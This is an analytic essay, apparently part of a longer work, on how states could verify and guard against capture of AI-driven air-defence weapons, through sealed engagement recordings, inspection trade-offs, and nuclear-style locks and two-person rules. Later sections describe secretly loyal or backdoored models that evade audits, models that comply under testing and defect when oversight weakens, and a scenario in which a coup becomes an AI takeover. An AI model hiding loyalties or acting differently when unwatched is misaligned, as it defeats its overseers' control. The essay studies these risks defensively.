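That result came from research on detecting malware, not from a treaty inspection. Mittelsteadt lists ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming among the things that could disturb the readings, and computer 217 stands near a powerful radar. He offered all these mechanisms as possibilities for engineers to investigate. The sensor he described was still theoretical, and he called DARPA's work on stronger scrambling a moonshot.

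### What wreckage can tell

If one of A's drones crashes on B's territory, B can take it apart without A's permission. Kallenborn recommends this sort of evidence because autonomous weapons need no rare materials or large factories that inspectors could monitor. Hobbyists, for example, have built automatic paintball turrets at home. Armies that use many drones also lose many of them, and a wreck may contain flight logs, images and parts with a traceable origin.

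A drone that has no means of receiving remote commands very likely operated autonomously. Kallenborn also treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. Mittelsteadt's warning about ordinary processors makes this second inference doubtful for small, cheap drones, which are also the ones B is most likely to obtain.

B can also study behaviour. Reactions faster than any human's, or hundreds of drones adapting together to events, suggest that a computer is making the decisions. However, drones flying a programmed route can look similar, and nobody is much concerned about that kind of autonomy.

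Investigators already examine commercial drones this way, comparing them with known components. But sophisticated military drones may be encrypted or built to destroy themselves, and in 2025 Kallenborn was still calling for research to establish whether a given weapon can act autonomously. A's interceptor blows up, and computer 217 stays in A's territory. Parts from a crashed patrol drone might reveal that a third state had tampered with A's supplies, but investigators couldn't tell from the wreck which of A's generals sent the drone.

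### One engagement, recorded and sealed

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking the human order instead of the weapon. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud (2014) argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a ban itself may be impractical to verify, but that a requirement that an accountable human decide on every use of force can be verified. A state would record each attack and keep the recording, and an international body would hold only the recording's digital fingerprint.

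Suppose computer 217 shows an unidentified aircraft approaching the coast. The operator is a captain and her commander is a colonel. Both have inserted physical keys that carry their identifying codes, and the battery doesn't work without these keys. The console and the launcher each contain a "glass box", a small recorder whose hardware and software both states can study.

| Time | Event | What A stores | What the glass boxes store |
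|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:30 | The part of the recording that will count as evidence begins | The data on the captain's screen, video of the console and her hands, her commands, both key codes | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:07 | The captain orders 217 to fire | The recording up to and including the order | At the console: the recording's fingerprint and the time |
| 14:02:09 | The interceptor leaves | The launcher's own data | At the launcher: the time, a fingerprint of the launcher's data and a copy of the console's entry |
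| Some weeks later | Inspectors visit | All the recordings | The inspectors copy the entries and check that the boxes work |
| Eight months later | B asks for an inquiry | A hands over the recording | The international body calculates its fingerprint again and compares |

If the two fingerprints match, A has handed over the same file that the console sealed at 14:02:07. The order must also come before the launch to have caused it. The copy in the launcher's box shows that this console and this launcher were in contact. In a variant of Altmann's updated scheme, weapons that destroy themselves would send their data to the control station before they strike. A's launcher survives the shot, so its box could stay with it.

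Gubrud and Altmann wanted a state to be able to reveal details selectively. A single fingerprint of the whole recording doesn't allow this, because the body needs the whole file to recalculate the fingerprint. State A would have to fingerprint the parts separately, and could then show the video of the captain's hands while keeping the radar data secret.

The international body would not publish the fingerprints. In the original scheme it would collect them at periodic inspections, so for some weeks only the glass box would protect them. (Any shared inspection equipment raises the question of whether both sides could trust it.) Altmann later suggested that consoles could send their entries to a national server, from which the body could download them more often. He thinks a thief who stole the database would learn nothing useful. That is true of the fingerprints, but the recorded times would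 show when A's batteries fired and how often, including in exercises. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that records of AI computing have the same problem, because a series of individually harmless reports, combined with other intelligence, can expose a state's schedules and capacity.

### What a forger would have to do

To replace the recording afterwards, a forger would need a second file with the same fingerprint. With a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, finding one by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, which is impossible in practice. Mittelsteadt notes that people have found serious flaws in some respected fingerprinting methods, and a treaty that runs for decades would need a way to change methods.

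A forger would do better to fake the recording before the console seals it. He would need a plausible radar picture, the codes from both keys and video of hands pressing the right controls, all ready before the launch. He would have plenty of time to prepare for a planned attack, and generated video makes the work easier than it was in 2013. But the fake radar picture would have to match what B's own radars detected of the same aircraft, which he could not fully know in advance.

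He could also bypass the console and leave no record. If B tracked an interceptor rising from A's coast at 14:02 and the body had no entry for that minute, A could not invent one later, and the missing entry would be evidence against A. This check works only for launches that somebody outside A notices, and a secret battery would have no glass box.

### Storage, lost records and late inquiries

Storage is the weakest objection. Two video streams of 10 megabits per second, kept for two minutes, take up about 300 megabytes. At that rate, 10,000 engagements would take up three terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Altmann says that armed forces already record remote attacks routinely and that the extra equipment would cost little compared with the weapons.

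Lost and incomplete records are a more serious problem. If B's aircraft destroy the battery ten minutes after the launch, they may destroy the recording too. An honest government and a cheating one would then give the same explanation. A could send copies elsewhere immediately, provided nobody jammed the link. But even a complete recording of the console would not show why the computer marked the aircraft as hostile. The Lieber Institute lists producing auditable decision logs as another unsolved problem in autonomous weapons.

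Altmann wants the inquiry to wait until the data no longer matter to the fighting. He expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year. A war can last longer than that, and A could reasonably refuse to show what its radars detect while B's aircraft are still attacking. After several years the officers may be dead and another government may hold the archive. Investigators could still use the fingerprints to prove that a file was missing or altered, but not what had been in it.

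The two states would also have to decide how many records B may demand. Altmann would allow random checks as well as challenges based on suspicion. Daley describes a similar dispute in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

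In April 2024 Altmann still listed developing the glass boxes, testing them in simulations and systematically studying ways of cheating as work to be done. How to include automatic close-in defences was also unresolved. Gubrud and Altmann would let these defences fire on their own at incoming missiles under human supervision, but would make the system wait for a person whenever time allowed. For much of A's network, the order worth recording might therefore be the one that switched on automatic mode.

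### A genuine order from the wrong person

The scheme was designed to show that a human decided, and it also works fairly well against capture by the system itself. If 217 fires with no order from the console, the glass boxes reveal it, but only after the interceptor has launched. If altered software fired without an order, the glass boxes would show the same missing order, whoever had installed the software.

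Recording human orders is much less useful against a faction, because a valid key, like a valid code, doesn't show that the government approved the order. Gubrud and Altmann admit that even proving which person gave a command is difficult, and a key can be stolen or lent. The recording also begins at the console, so it would omit a telephone call telling a colonel to fire, and a government that had secretly ordered the attack could blame him. If a coup succeeds, its leaders control the archive and decide which records to hand over.

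The captain may not have been acting freely either. A camera pointed at her hands won't show a man standing behind her chair with a pistol. A wider view might, but it would also show B's investigators more of the command post.

The commander may also have been deceived. Gubrud and Altmann require that a commander be able to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or on processed data. An air-defence officer can hardly meet that standard, because she sees symbols that software has drawn from radar echoes. If the software labels an airliner as a bomber, the record will show a properly authorised decision to shoot down a bomber. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a similar case, in which a command system keeps correct authentication logs while its internal reasoning moves towards a strike that doesn't appear in the logs.

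Even accurate information may come too fast for anyone to weigh. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points to targeting systems that produce thousands of outputs and leave people seconds to judge them. A captain who approved every recommendation without weighing it would still produce a perfect set of records.

A could reduce the risk of deception by sealing the raw radar data together with the picture on the screen. Investigators could then check whether the computer had shown the captain what the radar received. But the files would be far larger, and A would be offering to show B how well its radars work.

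## The case that inspection gives a rival a way in

Like the raw radar data, most of the checks described so far would show B something it could use against A. Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Arming is expensive, and rivals could negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors go anywhere. They set out to explain why states refuse such inspections.

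### How the room for a deal disappears

Their model has one state, A, that may arm and another, B, that watches it. (The paper uses the letters the other way round.) In each round B either offers A a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step, such as an attack or an arms build-up. If B makes an offer, A decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If A accepts, it can still try to arm in secret, which costs money and may fail. B then receives a signal that sometimes misses secret arming but never raises a false alarm. Inspectors make the signal more reliable.

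Two assumptions matter most. The first is that conflict destroys value, so an agreement always leaves something for the two sides to share. The second is that inspection can improve only B's prospects in a war, because A would already have revealed any secret it gained from revealing.

An agreement with inspectors must then meet two conditions. B must be likely enough to detect cheating that A prefers to comply, which sets a minimum level of openness (the transparency requirement). But B must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement, which sets a maximum (the security requirement). A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

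Suppose A promises to remove automatic mode from its network, and each state values the agreement at $20 billion. If A secretly keeps automatic mode and B doesn't notice, A gains $30 billion. If B notices, the agreement ends and A loses its $20 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, A's expected gain is $15 billion and its expected loss $10 billion, so it cheats. At 60 per cent both figures are $12 billion, and above that cheating doesn't pay.

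B's satellites and spies alone would give it a 20 per cent chance. Inspectors can raise that, but for every ten percentage points they add, B also learns enough about A's radars and bunkers to make a surprise attack worth $4 billion more. An attack would gain B nothing without inspectors, but $20 billion at 70 per cent. That is as much as the agreement is worth, so 70 per cent is the maximum. The two governments can agree on any inspection that gives B between a 60 and a 70 per cent chance, though small changes can eliminate that range.

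| Situation | Minimum that deters A from cheating | Maximum that is safe for A | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Inspections teach B twice as much about A's weaknesses | 60% | 45% | No |
| Secret cheating would gain A $60 billion | 75% | 70% | No |
| B's satellites and spies alone give a 60% chance | 60% | No inspectors needed | Yes |

These sums leave out parts of the model, including the cost of arming and the concessions one side can offer the other, but they show how a deal can fail even when neither government has become more hostile and A does not plan to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspectors learned nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because A could keep admitting more inspectors until B was sure to catch any cheating.

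### Inspectors in Saddam Hussein's palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, and Iraq between 1990 and 2003 comes closest to a case of capture. After the Gulf War the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at the presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein lived in them. The Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him.

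While inspectors were searching Iraq for banned weapons, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A general staff that knows this history has reason to suspect any inspector, so its refusal to admit them would be weak evidence that it has something to hide.

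Between the world wars, Britain had a different secret to protect, the low level of some of its stocks of war material. The naval treaties needed no inspectors, but limits on armies and air forces would have, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly be put to military use. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover the shortages, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had learned of the shortages. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

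The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that rivals can agree on inspections despite fears of exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes. American officials later devised a narrower scheme, in which a sensor at one missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Moscow also changed its mind, after Soviet political leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

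The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the contests, not how often fear of exposure prevented a deal. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home are an obstacle only because inspections thorough enough to satisfy them would be unsafe for the rival. The Iraqi and British records are good evidence that fear of exposure can block an agreement by itself, but weaker evidence that it explains most failures, because Coe and Vaynman selected the settings and every government's motives were more complicated than this.

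### Silos, fermenters and fire-control computers

Some weapons are easier to inspect safely than others. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely they are used for other things. Missiles in silos are easy to identify as military and have few other uses. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks like little else, so a rival can count silos by satellite without entering a base.

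Biology does badly on both. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to go inside and look closely. The building may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but still has no standing international body to verify compliance. Daley does not blame the technology alone. Governments negotiating a verification protocol also quarrelled over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. But the difficulty of inspecting fermenters made each of these quarrels harder to settle.

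A's interceptors are large and distinctive, like the silos, but its fire-control computers resemble the fermenters. Computer 217 may contain the same processors as a commercial server, and it uses the same radars, radio links and codes as the rest of A's defences. An inspector who examined it closely enough to rule out tampering could hardly avoid learning about those radars, links and codes.

Coe and Vaynman find the same division in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military sites, such as the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They think access to those bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack. All 400 of A's computers are at military sites.

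### Three inspections, or seven

In the model, the minimum level of openness follows from A's temptation to cheat. Real governments have to choose a minimum, and they argue about it at home. They also argue about it with each other, as in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. Instruments of the time couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so agreeing on a number might not have been enough.

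Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a state could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which does produce a much weaker seismic signal. Daley, following Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents assumed whatever geology and engineering would make this easiest and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult the excavation would be and what would happen to a government caught doing it. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much proof either side required.

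B's parliament could have the same debate about testing a sample of 20 computers. An opponent of the agreement would say the sample would probably miss a single altered computer, and a supporter would reply that it would probably expose wider tampering. Both would be right, so B's government would have to decide which attack it fears more. To guard against a single altered computer, inspectors would need to see almost everything A has.

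### How a check against capture could cause one

Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns governments that may cheat. In a capture, A's government may be the victim and would welcome a warning from B, which gives it a motive to cooperate that a cheating government lacks. But the information B needs to detect a capture is often close to what B would need to carry one out.

| What A gives B | How it helps B detect a capture | How B could misuse it |
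|---|---|---|
| The posts of the two officers who must approve automatic mode | B can check that the rule operates | B knows whom to bribe, threaten or kill |
| The text of the checkpoint program between the model and the launcher | B can confirm that only the operator's console can order fire | B can search for a flaw that lets another command through |
| Permission to fix a sensor beside computer 217 | The sensor notices altered software | The sensor may contain a hidden transmitter or interfere with the computer |
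| Permission to ping all 400 computers | Wrong fingerprints reveal altered software | Each ping is a message from B that A's computers must process, and a flaw in that process could let B in |

A can make some of these dangers small. For example, it could accept only pings of a fixed length and pass them through a separate machine before they reach the network, which would leave little room for hidden instructions. It can do much less about the officers. A rival can blackmail the same two people who can prevent a mutiny, and B can't verify the rule without learning something about how it works in practice.

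A third state could also steal B's inspection reports and use them as a guide to A's network, so A would depend on B's security as well as its own.

A dispute over commercial chips shows how quickly such suspicions arise. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to gain access, in its H20, an AI chip made for sale in China. In its notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said American experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* connects this demand to a bipartisan bill introduced that May.

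Nvidia denied that its chips contain anything that would let an outsider access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that chips should not have such features even if governments ask for them.

The published notice did not establish that the H20 had a backdoor. It named no expert and described no specific flaw, and the existence of a technology doesn't show that a particular chip contains it. Nvidia's denial didn't rule one out, because outsiders can't fully check a finished chip. The summons came about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, so it may also have been a move in a trade dispute.

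The case is still relevant to proposals for verification hardware. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could stop a chip from working until it received an update, if a group of states decided to do so. The Chinese regulator objected to the possibility of remote shutdown in a chip that Chinese companies were free not to buy. It would presumably object more strongly to an openly declared shutdown mechanism inside a weapon, much as Pakistan distrusted American locks for its nuclear weapons.

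### Showing less, showing it later

Supporters of inspection reply that A has options between full access and none. The simplest is to have B check compliance using what it can already see. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that a satellite photograph shows the same things whether B uses it to check a treaty or to plan an attack, so using it to check a treaty exposes nothing new about A. Small commercial satellites have made such images cheap and plentiful, and B can publish commercial images as evidence of a violation without exposing its own intelligence methods. A and B could use them to verify limits on launchers and their positions, but not on software.

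Where B does need access, A can restrict what leaves the site. Vaynman compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. A can decide where the inspector goes and even confiscate her notes, but it can't control where she looks or find out what she remembers. A camera has a fixed direction and resolution that both sides can agree on beforehand. Vaynman calls this property demonstrable control, meaning that the inspector can limit what it collects and prove that it has done so. Familiar equipment, even if outdated, is better for this than the newest because both sides understand what it can record. An information barrier limits what B learns even further by showing only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

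A could also combine reports, as in Harack and colleagues' daily bundles, or delay them, as in Altmann's inquiries months after an attack. Either way, B gets the information later. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden AI training project only after its completion provides information but no warning. The same is true of a report that arrives a month after an air-defence network is captured.

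The two states could instead give the secrets to a neutral body that reports only whether A complies. In principle, this removes the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman doubt that it would in practice, because both sides must believe that the body is impartial and free of the rival's spies. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq even though they worked for the United Nations.

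### What tomorrow's software could find in today's reports

All these replies assume that A knows which information is harmless. Vaynman argued in 2021 that AI was undermining this assumption. A general staff used to have a good idea of what it had to hide. If B's computers can combine a limited inspection report with many other sources, A can no longer judge which detail would give B an advantage. B could try to reassure A by showing how its analysis works, but it would then reveal secrets of its own. Of the four technologies she examined, Vaynman expected small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. (She judged 3D printing to have mixed effects, and thought drones would help only where a state used them without the other's consent.)

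Daley developed the argument in August 2026, when AI systems were far more capable. He accepts that remote sensors and automated analysis can let states verify more while intruding less, but the same analysis also extracts more from whatever the host discloses. Suppose A sends B a daily report confirming only that every computer in its network gave the right reply. Over a year, late reports might reveal when A does its maintenance, especially if B compared their dates with satellite images and electricity use. B can also keep the reports and analyse them again with better software, so A has to consider what B might learn from them in 2036 as well as today.

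Daley expects this to produce a feedback loop. A fears what B could infer, so it discloses less. B is then less sure that A complies, and the agreement's opponents in B use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which increases A's fear. A better monitoring tool can therefore reduce the chance of an agreement, even if it works as intended.

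Daley proposes ways to slow the loop, though not to break it. Inspection equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone could do the same for large AI data centres against a hostile state. He also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear-test monitoring, and the eventual test-ban treaty used many of its ideas, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as unofficial exercises.

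Daley's argument is about monitoring AI training, and he doesn't estimate how much an intelligence service could learn from a year of restricted reports. A could get a rough estimate before signing anything by giving its own analysts a year of the proposed reports, along with everything B can see from outside, and asking them to reconstruct how the network operates. If they succeeded, A would know which reports to change, but if they failed, A would still have to guess what B could learn with its secret sources and the software it will have in ten years.

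## The case that capture by a state's own controllers must be prevented at home

All these bargains need a government in A that can sign them, admit inspectors and answer B's questions. If A's defence minister seizes the air-defence network to replace that government, he also takes over the office that deals with B's inspectors. He can send them home or tell them that nothing has changed. He may not have to lie about the software, because valid codes let him use the approved version. Verification between states works through governments, so it is weakest when the government, or whoever has just overthrown it, is the one capturing the system. People who stress this point want A to rely on its own laws, institutions and engineering to prevent capture.

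### An army that nobody has to persuade

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, but a leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal to him alone would not need their agreement. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, where autonomous weapons could obey one person or a small group. They expect armies to be cautious about such weapons, but they think military competition could push governments to adopt them before adequate safeguards exist.

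Suppose a faction in A wants to shoot down its own president's aircraft. If the order has to pass through 12 people, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, it gets through about 7 per cent of the time. If automation leaves only two people in the chain, it gets through 64 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each person decides independently, whereas in practice plotters choose whom to approach and officers watch what their colleagues do. But plotters would also find it easier to fill two posts than 12 with people who would comply.

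A head of state might arrange this openly, by having the network give his orders priority over everyone else's. It could also happen through a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its official users while advancing somebody else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI companies are best placed to create one. If AI systems did most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and an army could eventually install one of these models in its weapons.

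*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from basic backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. A secretly loyal model would have to work out what would help its master in unscripted situations. The paper rates sabotage that only makes a model less capable as fairly easy to detect, because users can measure its performance. But a secretly loyal fire-control model would perform well until the coup. In the experiments of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question secretly loyal models mostly failed to detect the loyalty.

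Davidson and colleagues address their proposals to AI companies and the state's own institutions. Companies should write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several institutions so that a few executives or officials don't have sole use of them. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

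For A, the last proposal might mean four suppliers with 100 fire-control computers each. A loyalty planted by one supplier would then affect only a quarter of the network. That would help, but 100 computers are more than enough to shoot down a president's aircraft. Using several suppliers also wouldn't stop a general whose codes work on all 400. The proposals for stopping such a general depend on ministries, courts and parliaments willing to enforce them, and a head of government who plans to stay in power illegally may control the ministries.

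In a comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader argues that the plotters would also be in danger, because someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A capture by a faction could therefore turn into a capture by the AI system. No one has yet carried out such a coup, so all these arguments rest on how coups have worked with soldiers and on what AI systems may soon be able to do.

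### Software that rejects an unlawful order

If soldiers are no longer there to refuse illegal orders, perhaps the software could refuse them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to put obeying the law above obeying the user. Agents here are systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. The law would impose duties on them directly, without giving them the rights of a legal person. A shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that before giving agents any official power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when instructed to break it.

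A could test the model in computer 217 by ordering it to fire on the president's aircraft, and reject the model if it complied. But if the defence ministry ran the tests, a plotter in the ministry could approve his own weapon. So a court, a parliamentary committee or an independent agency would have to run them, and it would need access to secrets that armed forces rarely share with such bodies.

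Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal half of the proposal is workable because some legal systems, including Spain's, already recognise entities that have duties without full legal personality. The engineering half is more doubtful. Researchers have caught capable models deceiving people and ignoring explicit prohibitions, so a model might obey the law during tests and stop once oversight weakened, which Hernandez Delgado calls performative compliance. Research on law-following AI is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed its research agenda in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

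Air defence is particularly hard because computer 217 receives only a radar track. Whether an order to fire is lawful depends on who is aboard the aircraft and who is entitled to command, and a plotter would lie about both. A fixed rule might work better than legal judgement. For example, the launcher could be built not to fire at any aircraft transmitting a secret government code, but B would then try to obtain the code for its own bombers.

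### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Nuclear forces have faced this conflict longer than any others. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that an American nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Engineers and officers call this the always/never problem. Every lock or extra officer makes unauthorised use less likely, but also adds a way for a genuine order to fail.

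If each of the 12 people in A's chain of command carries out a genuine order 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain works 89 per cent of the time. With two people, it works 98 per cent of the time. The automation that makes the president's aircraft easier to shoot down also makes the network more reliable against a missile, so A's generals could want it for honest reasons.

According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, American planners measure the "always" half by calculating the probability that crews will receive a valid message and take every step needed to commit a nuclear weapon, and the armed services report on it each year. By that definition, a crew that refuses a valid message lowers that probability, whatever its reasons.

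Permissive action links came from worry about the "never" half. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany found an aircraft on alert with operational American nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot to stop a takeoff without permission. The physicist Harold Agnew, who was with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

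The first locks had three-digit combinations. Later ones took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Bypassing a lock is usually easier than guessing its code, so designers buried the locks deep inside the weapon and made sure that tampering would disable it until it was sent back to the factory.

The armed services resisted the locks for years because a missing code could stop a lawful launch. Blair later claimed that the Air Force had set the unlock code in its missile silos to eight zeros, but the Air Force has denied this. Submarines went without such locks for decades because they might lose contact with headquarters. They relied on several physical keys and a procedure that involved most of the crew.

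The other main safeguard, the two-person rule, requires two officers to act at the same time to launch a missile. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) described this rule and the electronic locks after a coup in Pakistan raised the question of who controlled that country's new arsenal.

Locks and second launch officers protect the top of the chain of command from the people below. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, American safeguards focus on unauthorised use before the president gives permission, and control loosens after a first limited strike. Neither tool stops the president from ordering a nuclear strike alone. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, examines how concentrated this authority should be. Requiring a second official to agree would extend the two-person rule to the head of government, but that official might be dead or out of reach when missiles were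 on their way.

France may have used a cruder remedy in April 1961. While generals in Algeria were in revolt against President de Gaulle, the government detonated a nuclear device at its Saharan test site, reportedly so that the rebels couldn't take it. Destroying a weapon to keep it from being captured is a poor solution when the state needs that weapon every day.

### What remains when the crew goes

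| Tool | What makes it work | What happens when software replaces crews |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | The thief has no code and can't get round the lock | It survives as separate hardware between computer and launcher. A lock inside the fire-control program lasts only until someone changes the program |
| Codes held outside the unit | Seizing the weapon doesn't bring the codes with it | It survives for single shots, but automatic mode releases permission in advance |
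| Two-person rule | Either person can refuse | It survives where people still decide, such as the switch to automatic mode. Two copies of one model don't count as two people |
| Sensors that detect a normal flight | A warhead arms only after the acceleration of a real launch | They survive and prevent some accidents, but a faction that launches normally satisfies them |
| The crew's own doubts | People notice that something is wrong | They disappear, unless software can replace them |

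Automation weakens the two-person rule more than any other safeguard. In a missile silo, the second officer sits a few metres from the first and sees the same order. In A's network, two officers might approve automatic mode on Monday, and the computers could fire on Thursday at a target neither officer has seen. Shortening the approval period would help. If approval lapsed after six hours, plotters would need both officers to renew it four times a day. However, an incoming missile that arrived just after approval lapsed might get through.

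Two different models, from separate suppliers, could do part of the second officer's job. The launcher would fire only if both identified the target as hostile. That should catch many faults, as well as a loyalty planted in one model, but two models fed the same falsified radar picture would make the same mistake. They would also lack information an officer might have from elsewhere, such as rumours in the mess or the sight of tanks on the way to work.

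### The briefcase at Foros

Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates evidence that prosecutors gathered after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. Three officers kept watch over his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a nuclear strike, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from where he was staying.

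At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August their lines went dead, leaving only a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. Staff at the exchange told them there had been "a breakdown". General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer in charge that this was how it should be, that the outage would last 24 hours, and that the president knew about it.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the General Staff unit that maintained the president's link to the nuclear forces. He learned that evening that the link was down but not why. At 7:45 the next morning, fifteen hours after the link went down, a duty officer blamed a rock slide near Foros. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he understood that the explanation was false. That evening, after the terminal's memory had been erased, the crew flew it to Moscow. The Moscow Times reports that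 Gorbachev did not regain a nuclear link until he returned in the small hours of 22 August.

It is still uncertain who could have launched what in those three days. Boldyrev testified that nobody could command the nuclear forces without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president, and Tsypkin agrees with him. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases, but Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, claimed to have made all three useless himself. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters, though the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected a story that made the same claim, because nobody had established it.

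In the same story, a leading Soviet space scientist and several American experts argued that the command system had been at risk during the coup. Tsypkin later concluded that technical barriers had made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal, and that the weakness was political. The KGB controlled the president's telephones and cut them off, and officers who should have objected were too used to fearing the KGB to do so.

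The commanders of the missile forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters. Tsypkin attributes some of the military's reluctance to the new regime's weakness. Its nominal leader, Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, was drunk throughout, and officers feared what Gorbachev or Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, would do to them if it collapsed. Their reluctance was partly calculation rather than loyalty to the law, but it still left the plotters with less cooperation than they needed. Automated forces would have no commanders at that level, or far fewer, who could wait to see which side was winning.

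The episode would also have severely tested law-following software. The plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to continue and that Yanaev had replaced him. Under Soviet rules, the vice-president received a briefcase if the president died or left office. A program applying those rules to the official announcement might have accepted Yanaev. The briefcase officers had reason to doubt the story, because they knew that Gorbachev had seemed healthy and that nobody had cancelled his flight to Moscow.

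### What Washington could offer

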